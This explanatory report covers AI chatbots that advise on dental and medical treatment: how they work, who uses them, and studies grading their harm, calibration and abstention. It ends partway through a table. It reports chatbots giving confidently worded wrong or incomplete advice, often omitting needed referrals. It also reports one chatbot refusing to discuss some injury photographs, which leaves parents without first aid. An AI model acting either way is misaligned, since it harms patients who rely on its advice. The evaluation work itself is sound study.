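# AI chatbots that advise on dental and medical treatment: expert feedback, validation and oversight

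## Clinical chatbots in medicine and dentistry: who uses them and how they work

A clinical chatbot is a conversational program, built on a large language model, that answers questions about diagnosis or treatment for clinicians or patients. A general product such as ChatGPT acts as one when someone asks it about a sore tooth. Other products are made only for clinical questions, such as OpenEvidence, an information service for American doctors and nurse practitioners. Developers refine some of these programs with corrections from practising dentists and doctors, on the reasonable assumption that people who treat patients can recognise good advice. How safe this makes the advice depends partly on how the program produces an answer and partly on who acts on it.

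### From question to answer

*The role of large language models in dental diagnosis* (2025), a review by dental researchers in five countries, describes how a language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model splits the question into tokens and converts each one into numbers. Layers of calculation combine those numbers, and the last layer gives every possible next token a score. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

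Suppose the text so far reads "For a toothache without swelling, antibiotics are", and only three tokens can come next. "Not" scores 4, "rarely" scores 2 and "effective" scores 1. The formula gives them probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If the program always takes the highest-scoring token, it will always write "not". Most chatbots choose partly at random, so roughly one run in 24 will continue with "effective", and the wrong sentence will read as fluently as the others.

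The scores come from training. Developers run enormous quantities of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that govern the calculation, until it predicts each next token well. Further training on instructions and conversations enables it to answer questions. *Large AI Models in Dental Healthcare* (Helali, Abu Nada and colleagues, 2026) points out that at sufficient scale this produces systems that can reason through a case. But the basic procedure does not include consulting a guideline or examining a patient, and a model's answers can be consistent but wrong. When researchers asked an early version of ChatGPT questions based on European position statements about root canal treatment, its answers scored 85.44% for consistency and 57.33% for accuracy, according to *The role of large language models in dental diagnosis*.

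### What retrieval and fine-tuning add

Retrieval gives the model the guideline it lacks. Developers choose a set of documents, cut them into passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When a question arrives, the program converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then predicts its next tokens based on both. Helali and colleagues credit the method with keeping clinical knowledge current and reducing hallucination, the production of fluent but invented statements. It can still go wrong if the search returns the wrong passage or if nobody has replaced an outdated guideline.

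Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on selected examples, such as expert-written questions and answers. To save money and data, developers often freeze almost all of the existing parameters and train a small added set, commonly with LoRA or QLoRA. When a rule changes, developers can update a retrieval system by replacing a document, but a fine-tuned model keeps the old rule in its parameters until they train it again. Retrieval also lets a dentist who doubts an answer check the passage behind it, while fine-tuning alone provides no source passage. Many systems use both methods, and practitioners' corrections can enter through either.

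### Who consults them

Patients who ask a general chatbot about a symptom are the least protected users, because nobody has examined them and no clinician checks the answer before they act on it. The practice is already common in the United States. KFF's *Poll* (2026), from a health-policy research organisation, found in March that 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, most of them for quick advice and some because care was hard to afford or reach. By June, KFF (2026) reported that 29% did so at least monthly. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the largest increases among people aged 45 and over and among first-time users.

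*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Nearly all who used chatbots for health found the information helpful, and some had used them to reach a diagnosis on their own. These ratings are weak evidence of quality, since a patient whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured will also call it helpful, at least until the problem gets worse. *Ny undersøgelse* (Madsen, 2026), a Danish newspaper report, warns that people settle for a soothing answer and "google" the problem away.

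Clinicians who consult a reference tool can check the answer against their training and the patient they are treating. The best figures on this use come from a study of 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, published in *JAMA* in October 2026. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, monthly users of OpenEvidence rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and clinicians sent it 270 million queries over that time. Of these queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly about treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty, where it is sensible to look things up but they are least able to notice a wrong answer.

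Other systems are built into the clinic's own software. The earliest were scribes, which transcribe and summarise visits. The Miami Herald describes a second wave meant to guide diagnosis and treatment at the bedside, with at least one large scribe company adding decision support to its product. Hospitals buy such tools centrally. Landi (2026), in *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*, reported that Doximity, an online network for doctors that also sells clinical AI, had grown from 165 institutional buyers to more than 190 in a single quarter. A system with access to the record may have the patient's allergies without anyone typing them in. But it can also base its advice on an out-of-date medication list, and one bad setting affects every patient in the building.

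Headline figures for "AI use" combine all of this. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 81% of physicians use AI, but that includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, and 72% had at least one actual use. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the 2024 figure, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that more than half of physicians used AI daily. That figure comes from a survey by Doximity, which has products to sell, but its direction is consistent with the other evidence.

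### Dentistry is more hesitant

The Dental Defence Union, which represents British dental professionals in legal and disciplinary trouble, surveyed 242 of them and published the results in November 2026. *More than half of dental professionals using AI despite concerns* (Kaffash, 2026) reports that about 46% did not use AI in clinical practice. Among those who did, general tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot were the most common, ahead of scribes. Only 11.3% of all respondents used clinical decision support, a category wider than chatbots because it includes software for reading X-rays. A small number used AI to give advice. Of those who answered a question about workplace rules, 58.2% had no restrictions or guidance.

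The percentages are rough because there were only 242 respondents. Still, a dental professional who uses a chatbot is probably using the same product as patients do, and probably has no workplace policy on what to ask it.

The ADA Health Policy Institute's *Dentists Use AI to Make Appointments More Efficient* (2026) found that 43.3% of the American dentists surveyed used AI for at least one task, most commonly imaging and diagnostics (22.8%). Fewer than 5% used it for treatment recommendations, and 82.6% had no plans to. Dental Tribune's *Dentists turn to AI but hold back on treatment recommendations* notes that the sample was 552 dentists in private practice. Some of the large apparent difference between these dentists and the doctors who query OpenEvidence may come from the wording, since a dentist who checks an antibiotic dose with a chatbot may well not think of that as receiving a treatment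 recommendation.

### One toothache, three answers

The wording matters because a chatbot can answer the same question in ways that carry quite different risks. In an invented example, someone writes that a lower back tooth has throbbed for two days and wakes them at night, and asks whether antibiotics would help.

The chatbot might give only general information. For example, it might say that pain like this often comes from inflammation of the pulp, the living tissue inside the tooth, that antibiotics do not relieve it, and that dentists usually treat it by removing the pulp or the tooth. Anyone can check these statements in a textbook, and they are equally true for every reader.

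A dentist might ask the same question, adding that cold sets off a lingering ache and that there is no swelling or fever. A decision-support chatbot would link those findings to the likely diagnoses, compare root canal treatment with extraction, and list anything that would change the choice, such as a crack running down the root or signs of spreading infection. The dentist still chooses the treatment, and can verify the answer by checking it against a textbook and the findings, provided the findings are correct.

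Treatment advice tells a person what to do, such as skipping antibiotics, taking 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, or booking a root canal for this week. Most people with the same complaint might come to no harm from following this advice, but the ibuprofen could seriously harm someone who takes a blood thinner or has failing kidneys. A textbook can't settle whether the advice is right, because that depends on facts about the patient that the question leaves out.

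The line between information and instruction is blurry in practice. "Adults with dental pain often take ibuprofen" is phrased as information, but someone kept awake by toothache may read it as an instruction. Physicians seem to draw a similar line. The American Medical Association found that they were comfortable with patients asking chatbots general questions about health and medicines, but many wanted patients to avoid tasks that need clinical judgement, and nearly half never wanted patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results. *The role of large language models in dental diagnosis* describes a finding that points the same way. Researchers graded ChatGPT-4's answers on gum disease with DISCERN, a standard questionnaire for judging patient information. They rated the answers' reliability and overall quality as good, but the part on treatment choices often fell below the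 acceptable threshold.

### The Dental Loop prototype

*Dental Loop Chatbot* (2024) describes an early prototype chatbot for dentists, built by a team from North South University in Dhaka and the University of Adelaide. The team started from the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an openly available model. They fine-tuned it with QLoRA on guidelines from bodies such as the Australian and British dental associations, and added a search component that retrieves passages from the same texts. In some versions they also fine-tuned the search component to match dental questions to dental passages more closely.

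For a test they drew 15 factual questions from the guidelines. Human experts and a stronger language model graded the answers. The smaller model gave these results:

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Correct out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Basic instruction tuning | 3 |
| Fine-tuning on the guidelines | 2 |
| Retrieval with an off-the-shelf search component | 5 |
| Retrieval with a fine-tuned search component | 7 |
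| Fine-tuned model and fine-tuned search together | 10 |

Training the model on the guidelines produced no clear improvement by itself, since a difference of one question in 15 is indistinguishable from chance. Most of the gain came when the model was given the right passage. The top score was 10 out of 15 (67%), but with so few questions the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 88%. The paper describes accuracy as more reliable with the larger model, but the larger model's two reported scores, 5 and 7, are the same as the smaller model's with the same kinds of retrieval.

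The questions also came from the documents that the chatbot could search, so the test measured whether it could repeat a guideline, not whether it could apply one to a patient. The team acknowledged that it had not validated the chatbot with practitioners, because it lacked a large enough knowledge base and an interface that dentists could use while the system collected their feedback. It planned to collect that feedback later. The prototype was far from the "fully standardized and autonomous triaging system" that the team envisioned, since it got a third of its questions wrong even with access to the guidelines.

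### What dental systems can do now

Llama 2 is long out of date, but developers still build chatbots for dentists by adapting a general model through instructions, retrieval or fine-tuning. Helali and colleagues reviewed 97 studies from 2020 to 2026 and found that developers train dental models from scratch almost entirely for images, because large collections of dental X-rays exist and comparable collections of dental text do not. Specialised systems that handle images and text together, such as DentVLM and OralGPT, gave the strongest results on tasks that need both. General models did well on written cases, examinations and patient communication, but were less reliable when the diagnosis depended on an image. The best results overall came from combining a vision model that extracts the findings with a language model that explains them.

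Doctors face a similar choice of products. Spichak, a correspondent for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, describes a contested study in which leading general models outperformed the specialist tool OpenEvidence on benchmarks. The article also notes that there is little independent evidence that either type improves patient outcomes. In dentistry, even ordinary use is poorly documented. The *AI dental service rapid evidence assessment*, prepared for the General Dental Council, the British regulator, found that real-world adoption was still limited and large trials were lacking.

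Test scores have risen considerably since Dental Loop. Helali and colleagues cite scores of 95.0% for ChatGPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 on questions taken directly from root canal guidelines, although the top-scoring models still gave some confidently incorrect answers. GPT-4o scored only 82.5% on open-ended questions in the same field. In another of their examples, GPT-4 diagnosed diseases of the mouth and jaw from written descriptions with 80.18% accuracy, which fell to 61.80% when the descriptions did not follow a standard form. Newer models have replaced all of these and may handle untidy prose better, but they still cannot recover a finding that the dentist left out of the notes.

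## What makes clinical advice harmful

An accuracy score gives every wrong answer the same weight. A chatbot loses one mark for misstating the age at which a molar comes through, and one mark for telling a person whose throat is swelling shut to book a dental appointment. Judging safety means considering what could happen to someone who followed the advice, including whether harm would come from a wrong recommendation or an omission, and how serious it could be.

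### Commission, omission and severity

An action is appropriate when its expected benefit to the particular patient outweighs its expected harm. An error of commission is a recommendation to do something inappropriate, such as taking ibuprofen when the patient has failing kidneys. The same answer can also contain an error of omission, which is a failure to recommend something the patient needs, such as urgent treatment for a spreading infection.

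Severity is the harm that could follow if the patient did only what the answer recommended. It has little to do with how bad the mistake looks. An invented journal reference may hurt nobody, while an answer that is correct in every sentence can still cause harm by leaving out an essential instruction. Omissions are also harder to spot than false statements, because a careful reader can look up what an answer says, but only someone who already knows the subject will notice what is missing.

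### A knocked-out tooth

If a permanent tooth comes out whole, the best first aid is to put it straight back. *Guidelines for the Management of Traumatic Dental Injuries* (Fouad, Abbott and colleagues, 2020), written for the International Association of Dental Traumatology, advises bystanders to pick the tooth up by the crown, rinse it gently if it is dirty, push it into the socket and have the patient bite on a cloth to hold it there. If that is impossible, the tooth should go into milk or, failing that, a special salt solution, saliva or saline. Speed matters because most cells in the periodontal ligament, the tissue that attaches the root to the bone, are no longer viable after 30 minutes of drying out. After an hour the long-term outlook is poor, but replanting is still almost always right, because a dentist can remove the tooth later, while a decision not to replant can't be reversed.

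A knocked-out baby tooth should not be put back. Day, Flores and colleagues (2020), in the part of the same guidelines that covers baby teeth, say the main reason is that the child might inhale the tooth. Replanting can also damage the permanent tooth developing underneath, and a small child would then need splinting and root canal treatment. The NHS's *Knocked-out tooth* gives the British public both instructions. *Emergency management of sport-related orofacial trauma* (2026) lists the 2020 revision of the guidelines as the latest.

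Pushing a knocked-out tooth back in is the best advice for an adult, but it is an error of commission for a three-year-old, whose baby tooth should be left out. An adult who is wrongly told to leave the tooth out may lose it. If a parent writes only that a seven-year-old has knocked out a front tooth, the chatbot has to ask whether it is a baby or permanent tooth, or explain how to tell, because children of that age have both. Even for adults, severe gum disease, immunosuppression or a serious heart condition can rule out replanting.

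The severity of the two mistakes is hard to compare because graders must weigh a likely, limited harm against a less certain but more serious one. If a permanent tooth isn't replanted, the patient will probably lose it. Replanting a baby tooth may do no lasting damage, but it could lead to a medical emergency.

### A swelling that makes swallowing difficult

For an ordinary dental abscess, the NHS's *Symptoms of a dental abscess* recommends an urgent dental appointment, with painkillers and soft food in the meantime. But anyone who finds it hard to breathe, speak or swallow should call 999 or go to A&E, and should not drive there. NHS 111 Wales' *Swelling (mouth and face)* also recommends emergency care for facial swelling that makes swallowing difficult. This is because difficulty swallowing is one sign that the infection may be threatening the airway, according to RCEMLearning's *Management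 (general and specific)*, teaching material for emergency doctors. Patients with such signs need urgent review by an anaesthetist and a maxillofacial surgeon.

A chatbot that gave this patient the ordinary abscess advice would make a severe error of omission, even if everything it said about abscesses was true. The patient might spend the night waiting for a dental appointment instead of going to hospital. Sending everyone with toothache to hospital would avoid that error but introduce many smaller errors of commission.

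### Potential harm and actual harm

The errors described so far are potential harms, meaning they could injure a patient if somebody followed the advice. Actual harm is an injury that would not have happened without the advice. A potential harm becomes actual only if someone reads the answer, believes it and acts on it, nobody corrects the mistake in time, and the patient is unlucky enough to be injured.

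Suppose 1,000 people with dental emergencies consult a chatbot, and 100 of the answers contain a potentially severe error. If 40 of those 100 people follow the advice without checking it, and a quarter of the 40 are injured as a result, the rate of potential harm is 10% and the rate of injury is 1%, or 10 people. If people trusted the chatbot more and 80 of them followed the faulty advice, injuries would double without any change in its answers.

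It is uncertain how many people would follow such advice. Aboalshamat, Demyati and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI chatbots be reliable in dental emergencies?*, surveyed 441 adults in Saudi Arabia and found that 29% had used a chatbot for information about a dental emergency. Their willingness to make decisions based on a chatbot's recommendations averaged 3.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. The team recruited participants through social media, so the figures may not hold for the wider population.

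Actual harm also depends on what the person would have done otherwise. An answer that says only to keep a knocked-out adult tooth in milk omits the best step, but it still helps a parent who was about to wrap the tooth in a tissue.

### The NOHARM benchmark

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a medical benchmark, or standard set of test cases, around these distinctions. They selected 100 cases from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question about a patient. They chose ten cases from each of ten specialties, none of them dental, and changed incidental details so that nobody could identify the patients.

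To list what a doctor might do in each case, the team then asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions and merged the duplicates, which left 4,249 possible actions across the 100 cases. A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, rated the actions from 1 to 9, with three physicians rating each action independently.

A score of 7 or more meant that a good answer should include the action, and a score of 3 or less meant that it should not. Scores from 4 to 6 marked uncertain actions. Errors were more severe the further the action's score was from the middle of the scale. Leaving out an action rated 9, or recommending one rated 1, was a potentially severe error. Errors on actions rated 8 or 2 corresponded to moderate harm, and errors on those rated 7 or 3 to mild harm. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. In the paper's simplified example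 of an uncomplicated urinary infection, appropriate actions include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Opioids and referral to the emergency room are inappropriate.

In one real case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and its answer was graded as having no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive medication. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker response.

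The latest version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Its automated tests ran in May and June 2026. Depending on the system, potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The retrieval tools had the lowest rates, and the differences among the four were not statistically significant. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Every model performed worse when the researchers altered details that should not have affected the advice, such as an irrelevant item in the medical history.

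Some of the omissions reflect strict grading by a language model, which often marked an action as missing when an answer only implied it. The model's grades still agreed with physicians' grades about as well as physicians' grades agreed with one another. Many of the missing actions were counselling or follow-up, which an experienced doctor may supply from habit but a patient may not know exist.

Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing. This "do nothing" option had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, and even the worst model had only about two-thirds of that rate. Doing better than no advice is a weak test, since the usual alternative to a chatbot is a doctor working without one, a comparison the team made in a separate randomized study. The 37% also reflects the choice of cases, which were puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist. Among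 healthy people worried about a harmless symptom, doing nothing would usually be safe, and unnecessary treatment would be the greater danger.

### Weighing errors by severity

Wu and colleagues combined the errors into one score using two standard measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of an answer's recommendations that are appropriate, so errors of commission lower it. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the answer includes, so omissions lower it. In the severity-weighted versions, a mild action counts as 1, a moderate one as 8 and a severe one as 24.

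The following ratings are invented. They concern an adult who has just knocked out a tooth and two possible answers.

| Action | Rating | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the tooth back at once | 9 | 24 | No | Yes |
| See a dentist immediately | 8 | 8 | Yes | No |
| Hold the tooth by the crown | 7 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Scrub the root clean | 2 | 8 | Yes | No |

Without weights, answer A has a precision and a recall of 2 out of 3, or 67%. Answer B makes one recommendation, which is correct, so its precision is 100%, but its recall is 33%. The F1 score combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is 67% for A and 50% for B, so A scores higher even though a patient who followed it would probably lose the tooth.

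With weights, A's precision is (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 1 + 8), or 53%, and its recall is (8 + 1) ÷ (24 + 8 + 1), or 27%. B's precision stays at 100%, and its recall is 24 ÷ 33, or 73%. The F1 scores become 36% for A and 84% for B.

Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they produced a stable ranking of the models, not to show that a severe injury is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The scoring gives half credit to a partly correct recommendation, such as the right drug at a different dose. That is reasonable for most drugs but generous for one with a narrow margin between a helpful dose and a poisonous one. On the real cases, nearly all models had lower recall than precision, which is consistent with the large share of omissions.

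### What a harm rate cannot show

A potential-harm rate of 2.9% is based on advice that no patient received. Physicians, most of them specialists with experience of academic hospitals, rated the severity of the potential harm, and the score counts an error in full even if a doctor or pharmacist would have caught it. The rate therefore does not mean that 29 in every 1,000 patients would be injured, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading their figures as "real-world clinical event rates".

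The benchmark could also understate the danger, because the researchers added clarifying details to the cases, while a frightened patient may leave out the most important symptom. To measure how many injuries a chatbot causes or prevents, researchers would have to follow patients who use it and compare them with similar patients who got their advice elsewhere.

### Braces, aligners and missing examinations

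The dental studies are smaller, and they grade whole answers instead of individual actions. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, tested whether chatbots would steer patients towards clear aligners or fixed braces before anyone had examined them. They wrote 40 fictional scenarios in Turkish. For each, three orthodontists independently chose one of five directions: aligners, fixed braces, either, no decision without an examination, or advanced specialist or surgical evaluation. The majority choice was the reference standard for scoring the chatbots' advice.

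The researchers put each scenario once to each of four chatbots on 20 May 2026. Two other orthodontists, who had not seen what the first three chose, classified the 160 answers. They recorded a safety concern when advice was potentially misleading or clinically inappropriate. The experts wanted an examination or an advanced evaluation first in 19 scenarios, and the last column shows how often each chatbot recommended neither.

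| Chatbot | Matched the experts | Safety concern | Missed referral, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Thinking) | 82.5% | 15.0% | 2 |
| Claude (Sonnet 5) | 67.5% | 20.0% | 6 |
| Copilot (Smart mode) | 42.5% | 42.5% | 17 |
| Gemini (3.5 Flash) | 37.5% | 62.5% | 16 |

The most common error was again one of omission, a missing referral, and it often occurred with one of commission. Gemini recommended aligners in 29 of the 40 scenarios, while the experts favoured them in seven. Its unsafe answers were also often worded overconfidently. All four chatbots matched the experts every time on the five mild cases.

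Answers that disagreed with the experts were not always unsafe. Of the 68 that differed from the majority, 19 raised no safety concern. For instance, a chatbot might have asked for an examination where the experts thought either appliance would do. But seven of the 92 answers that matched the experts did raise a concern, including four of ChatGPT's six.

The ranking depends partly on which expert is right. All three experts agreed on only 17 scenarios. When Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan replaced the majority choice with the dissenting one in the other 23, the match rates became 57.5% for ChatGPT, 52.5% for both Claude and Copilot, and 42.5% for Gemini, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. This is a harsh test because it always uses the outvoted expert's choice. It does not affect the safety concerns, which came from the other two orthodontists, so the evidence for a safety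 gap is stronger than the evidence for a gap in agreement. However, each chatbot answered each question only once and might have answered differently if asked again.

The safety scale also did not grade severity, so a false hope of avoiding metal braces and a missed need for jaw surgery could each count as one concern. Gemini's 62.5% and NOHARM's 24.6% therefore measure different things and cannot be compared directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released more capable models since May. Microsoft did not disclose which model Copilot's Smart mode used, so readers cannot tell from the study whether that model is out of date.

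### Dental injuries and emergencies

Knocked-out teeth have been a weak point for chatbots that work from photographs. In *Evaluation of the Performance of Artificial Intelligence Based Chatbots*, Çege, Cömert and colleagues (2025) sent ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced 80 photographs of injured mouths, each with the same message saying that the tooth hurt and asking what to do before seeing a dentist. Four paediatric dentists scored the answers from 1 to 5 against ToothSOS, the first-aid app of the International Association of Dental Traumatology. Overall, 71.3% of ChatGPT-4o's answers and 53.8% of Gemini's received one of the top two scores.

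The order reversed for knocked-out teeth. Half of Gemini's answers received one of the top two scores, while none of ChatGPT-4o's did. The results table lists ten cases of knocked-out teeth, although the paper's description of the photographs gives nine. Çege and colleagues conclude that Gemini performed much better on these injuries, but four of its ten answers received the lowest score, for being completely incorrect or irrelevant, compared with one of ChatGPT-4o's. Although Gemini was better on average, which chatbot was safer depends on how much harm the worst answers could do.

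Gemini also refused to discuss seven of the original 87 photographs, and the researchers dropped those cases for both chatbots. This meant both were compared on the same photographs, but it excluded one kind of omission from the results, a refusal that leaves a parent without first aid advice.

Both models have long been superseded, but the study still illustrates the difference between recalling a rule and recognising when it applies. Çege and colleagues cite earlier research in which ChatGPT-4 scored 95.6% on true-or-false questions written by paediatric dentists. Those questions stated the subject in words, whereas with the photographs the chatbot had to work out that a tooth was missing. Written questions can be difficult too. Helali and colleagues describe a trauma benchmark on which accuracy was solid overall but lower for complex cases such as luxation injuries, in which a blow loosens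 or displaces a tooth.

Newer models do well when people describe an emergency in writing. In November 2025, Aboalshamat and colleagues asked the free versions of five chatbots 50 questions in Arabic, drawn from the public and from surgeons. Two oral and maxillofacial surgeons rated the accuracy of the answers out of 5. The average scores were 4.87 for Gemini 3, 4.67 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.62 for DeepSeek 3.2, 4.60 for ChatGPT-5.1 and 4.08 for Grok (listed as version 1.3.40). The two surgeons knew which chatbot had written each answer, and their ratings agreed only modestly. Newer models have also since superseded the versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tested here.

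A high average score can hide a dangerous answer. If 49 answers score 5 and one scores 1, the average is 4.92, higher than any chatbot achieved here. Aboalshamat and colleagues asked about taking antibiotics for pulpitis, inflammation inside the tooth, without visiting a dentist. Grok generally discouraged this, but it named specific antibiotics and doses for people who could not get dental care within 24 hours. The researchers feared that this would encourage people to medicate themselves. A reader allergic to one of the listed antibiotics could be seriously harmed.

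Human advisers make mistakes in the same areas. *How Well Are Dental Students Equipped to Handle Traumatic Dental Injuries* (2026) reports that students answered 59.6% of questions about dental trauma correctly and knew least about knocked-out permanent teeth. Only 12.7% would have started root canal treatment within two weeks of replanting a mature tooth, as Fouad and colleagues recommend. The students and the chatbots took different tests, so their scores do not show which would give a parent safer advice.

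## When a wrong answer sounds certain

Whether a patient follows dangerous advice may depend partly on how certain it seems. "Certain" can describe four properties of a chatbot's answer, and an answer can have one without the others.

### Four kinds of certainty

Fluent wording is smooth, assured prose. A chatbot writes this way because its training text is fluent, whether or not its facts are right. Stated confidence is what the chatbot writes when asked how sure it is, such as "90%". Internal probabilities are how likely the chatbot calculates each possible next token to be. Consistency is how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If it recommends extracting a tooth in seven out of ten runs, its consistency is 70%.

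A chatbot generates its stated confidence as text, so it may not match the model's internal probabilities. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 500 medical exam questions with the correct option removed. A small open version of Llama 3 stated an average confidence of 97%, while the internal probability of its chosen option averaged 28%. For GPT-4o the two figures were close, at 86% and 88%, but it still picked a wrong option on 62% of the questions.

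Another weakness of internal probabilities is that they apply to wordings. If a model could write either "extract the tooth" or "take the tooth out", it divides the probability between them even though the advice is the same. Developers do not always expose these numbers, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not obtain them for GPT-5. Anyone can measure consistency, but a model that has learned a wrong rule may repeat it every time. When researchers questioned an early version of ChatGPT about root canal treatment, its answers were far more consistent than accurate. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used consistency to measure confidence and found that even the best models it tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident.

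### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a chatbot is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct.

The Brier score measures the gap between a chatbot's stated confidence and whether its answers were right. Each answer counts as 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average squared difference between that number and the stated confidence, written as a fraction. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a chatbot that always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25.

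Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is the average of (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, for each right answer and 0.9², or 0.81, for each wrong one. That comes to (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.25, no better than if it had stated 50% every time. If the chatbot had stated 70% instead, the same answers, including the same 30 errors, would have scored (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) ÷ 100 = 0.21.

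A chatbot that gets 70 of 100 answers right and gives each one a confidence of 70% is calibrated, but its users can't tell which 30 answers to distrust. If it instead gave 90% for 60 answers, of which 54 were right, and 40% for the other 40, of which 16 were right, it would still have 70 right answers and perfect calibration. Its Brier score would improve to 0.15, however, because 24 of the 30 errors would be among the answers with low confidence.

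Many studies report expected calibration error instead. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The error is 0.20 for the chatbot that always says 90%. It is zero for both calibrated versions, even though their Brier scores differ.

### How well calibrated medical models are

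In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 exam questions from 20 medical specialties and asked each model how sure it was. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 91.1%, with a calibration error of 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate, at 90.4%, but was overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, 0.060, and answered 88.6% of the questions correctly. The average calibration error ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

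An error of 0.10 does not imply any "confidently wrong" recommendations, although Boie and colleagues argue that it means at least one such recommendation in ten decisions. The measure also counts underconfidence, and a model that assigns 60% confidence to its answers and is right half the time has an error of 0.10 without any high-confidence answers.

Older and smaller models did worse. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for the models' stated confidence on 2,487 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.42 for Phi-3-Mini, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would score. Internal probabilities scored better than stated confidence for every model, although GPT-4o improved only from 0.10 to 0.09.

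In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) studied 11 models on general, non-medical tests and found an average confidence of 88% but an accuracy of 79%. The models were most overconfident on the hardest tests and underconfident on easy ones, as psychologists have long found people to be. If the same pattern holds for clinical questions, a chatbot's confidence is least reliable on the difficult cases for which a dentist would most want a second opinion.

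All the open models tested in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) were also overconfident about medical images, and the larger ones were no better. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports that older chatbots presented 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence. Applying these results to a dentist who uploads an X-ray is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one until someone tests it.

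In their study of chatbot answers about aligners and braces, Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan recorded whether either of two orthodontists had flagged an unsafe answer as overconfident. At least one orthodontist flagged 19 of Gemini's 25 unsafe answers, 3 of Claude's 8, 2 of ChatGPT's 6 and none of Copilot's 17. A patient who treated overconfident wording as the warning sign would therefore have caught most of Gemini's unsafe answers but missed all of Copilot's, nearly all of which failed to recommend a necessary examination.

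### Declining to answer

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer when there is too little information to support one. Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in their questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option most often, but only 38% of the time, and GPT-5 chose it 19% of the time. GPT-5's stated confidence fell from 81% on the ordinary questions, where it was slightly underconfident, to 69% on the altered ones. Warning the models that clinical details might be missing barely changed their confidence.

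The test is a little unfair, because the questions contained all the clinical facts and lacked only the right option. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) used a more accurate label, "None of the other answers is correct", and told the models that such an option might apply. On American exam questions, four newer models wrongly chose another option 6% to 18% of the time. On questions from the Indian collection that Tahermazandarani and colleagues used, the rate was 25% to 41%, far below GPT-5's 81%.

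A model's uncertainty may depend largely on whether it is offered a way to abstain. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that adding an explicit option to abstain affected models' uncertainty far more than removing a crucial fact from the question. A patient who types a question into a chatbot doesn't supply that option.

Afrasyab's main experiment is closer to that situation. It used 50 medical conversations with the second half of the user's last message deleted, and measured how often each model gave a confident, definitive answer as if nothing were missing. GPT-5.5 first graded all the answers, including its own. All four models then graded them, and the last column leaves out each model's grades for its own answers.

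| Model | Overconfident answers, graded by GPT-5.5 | Graded by models from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
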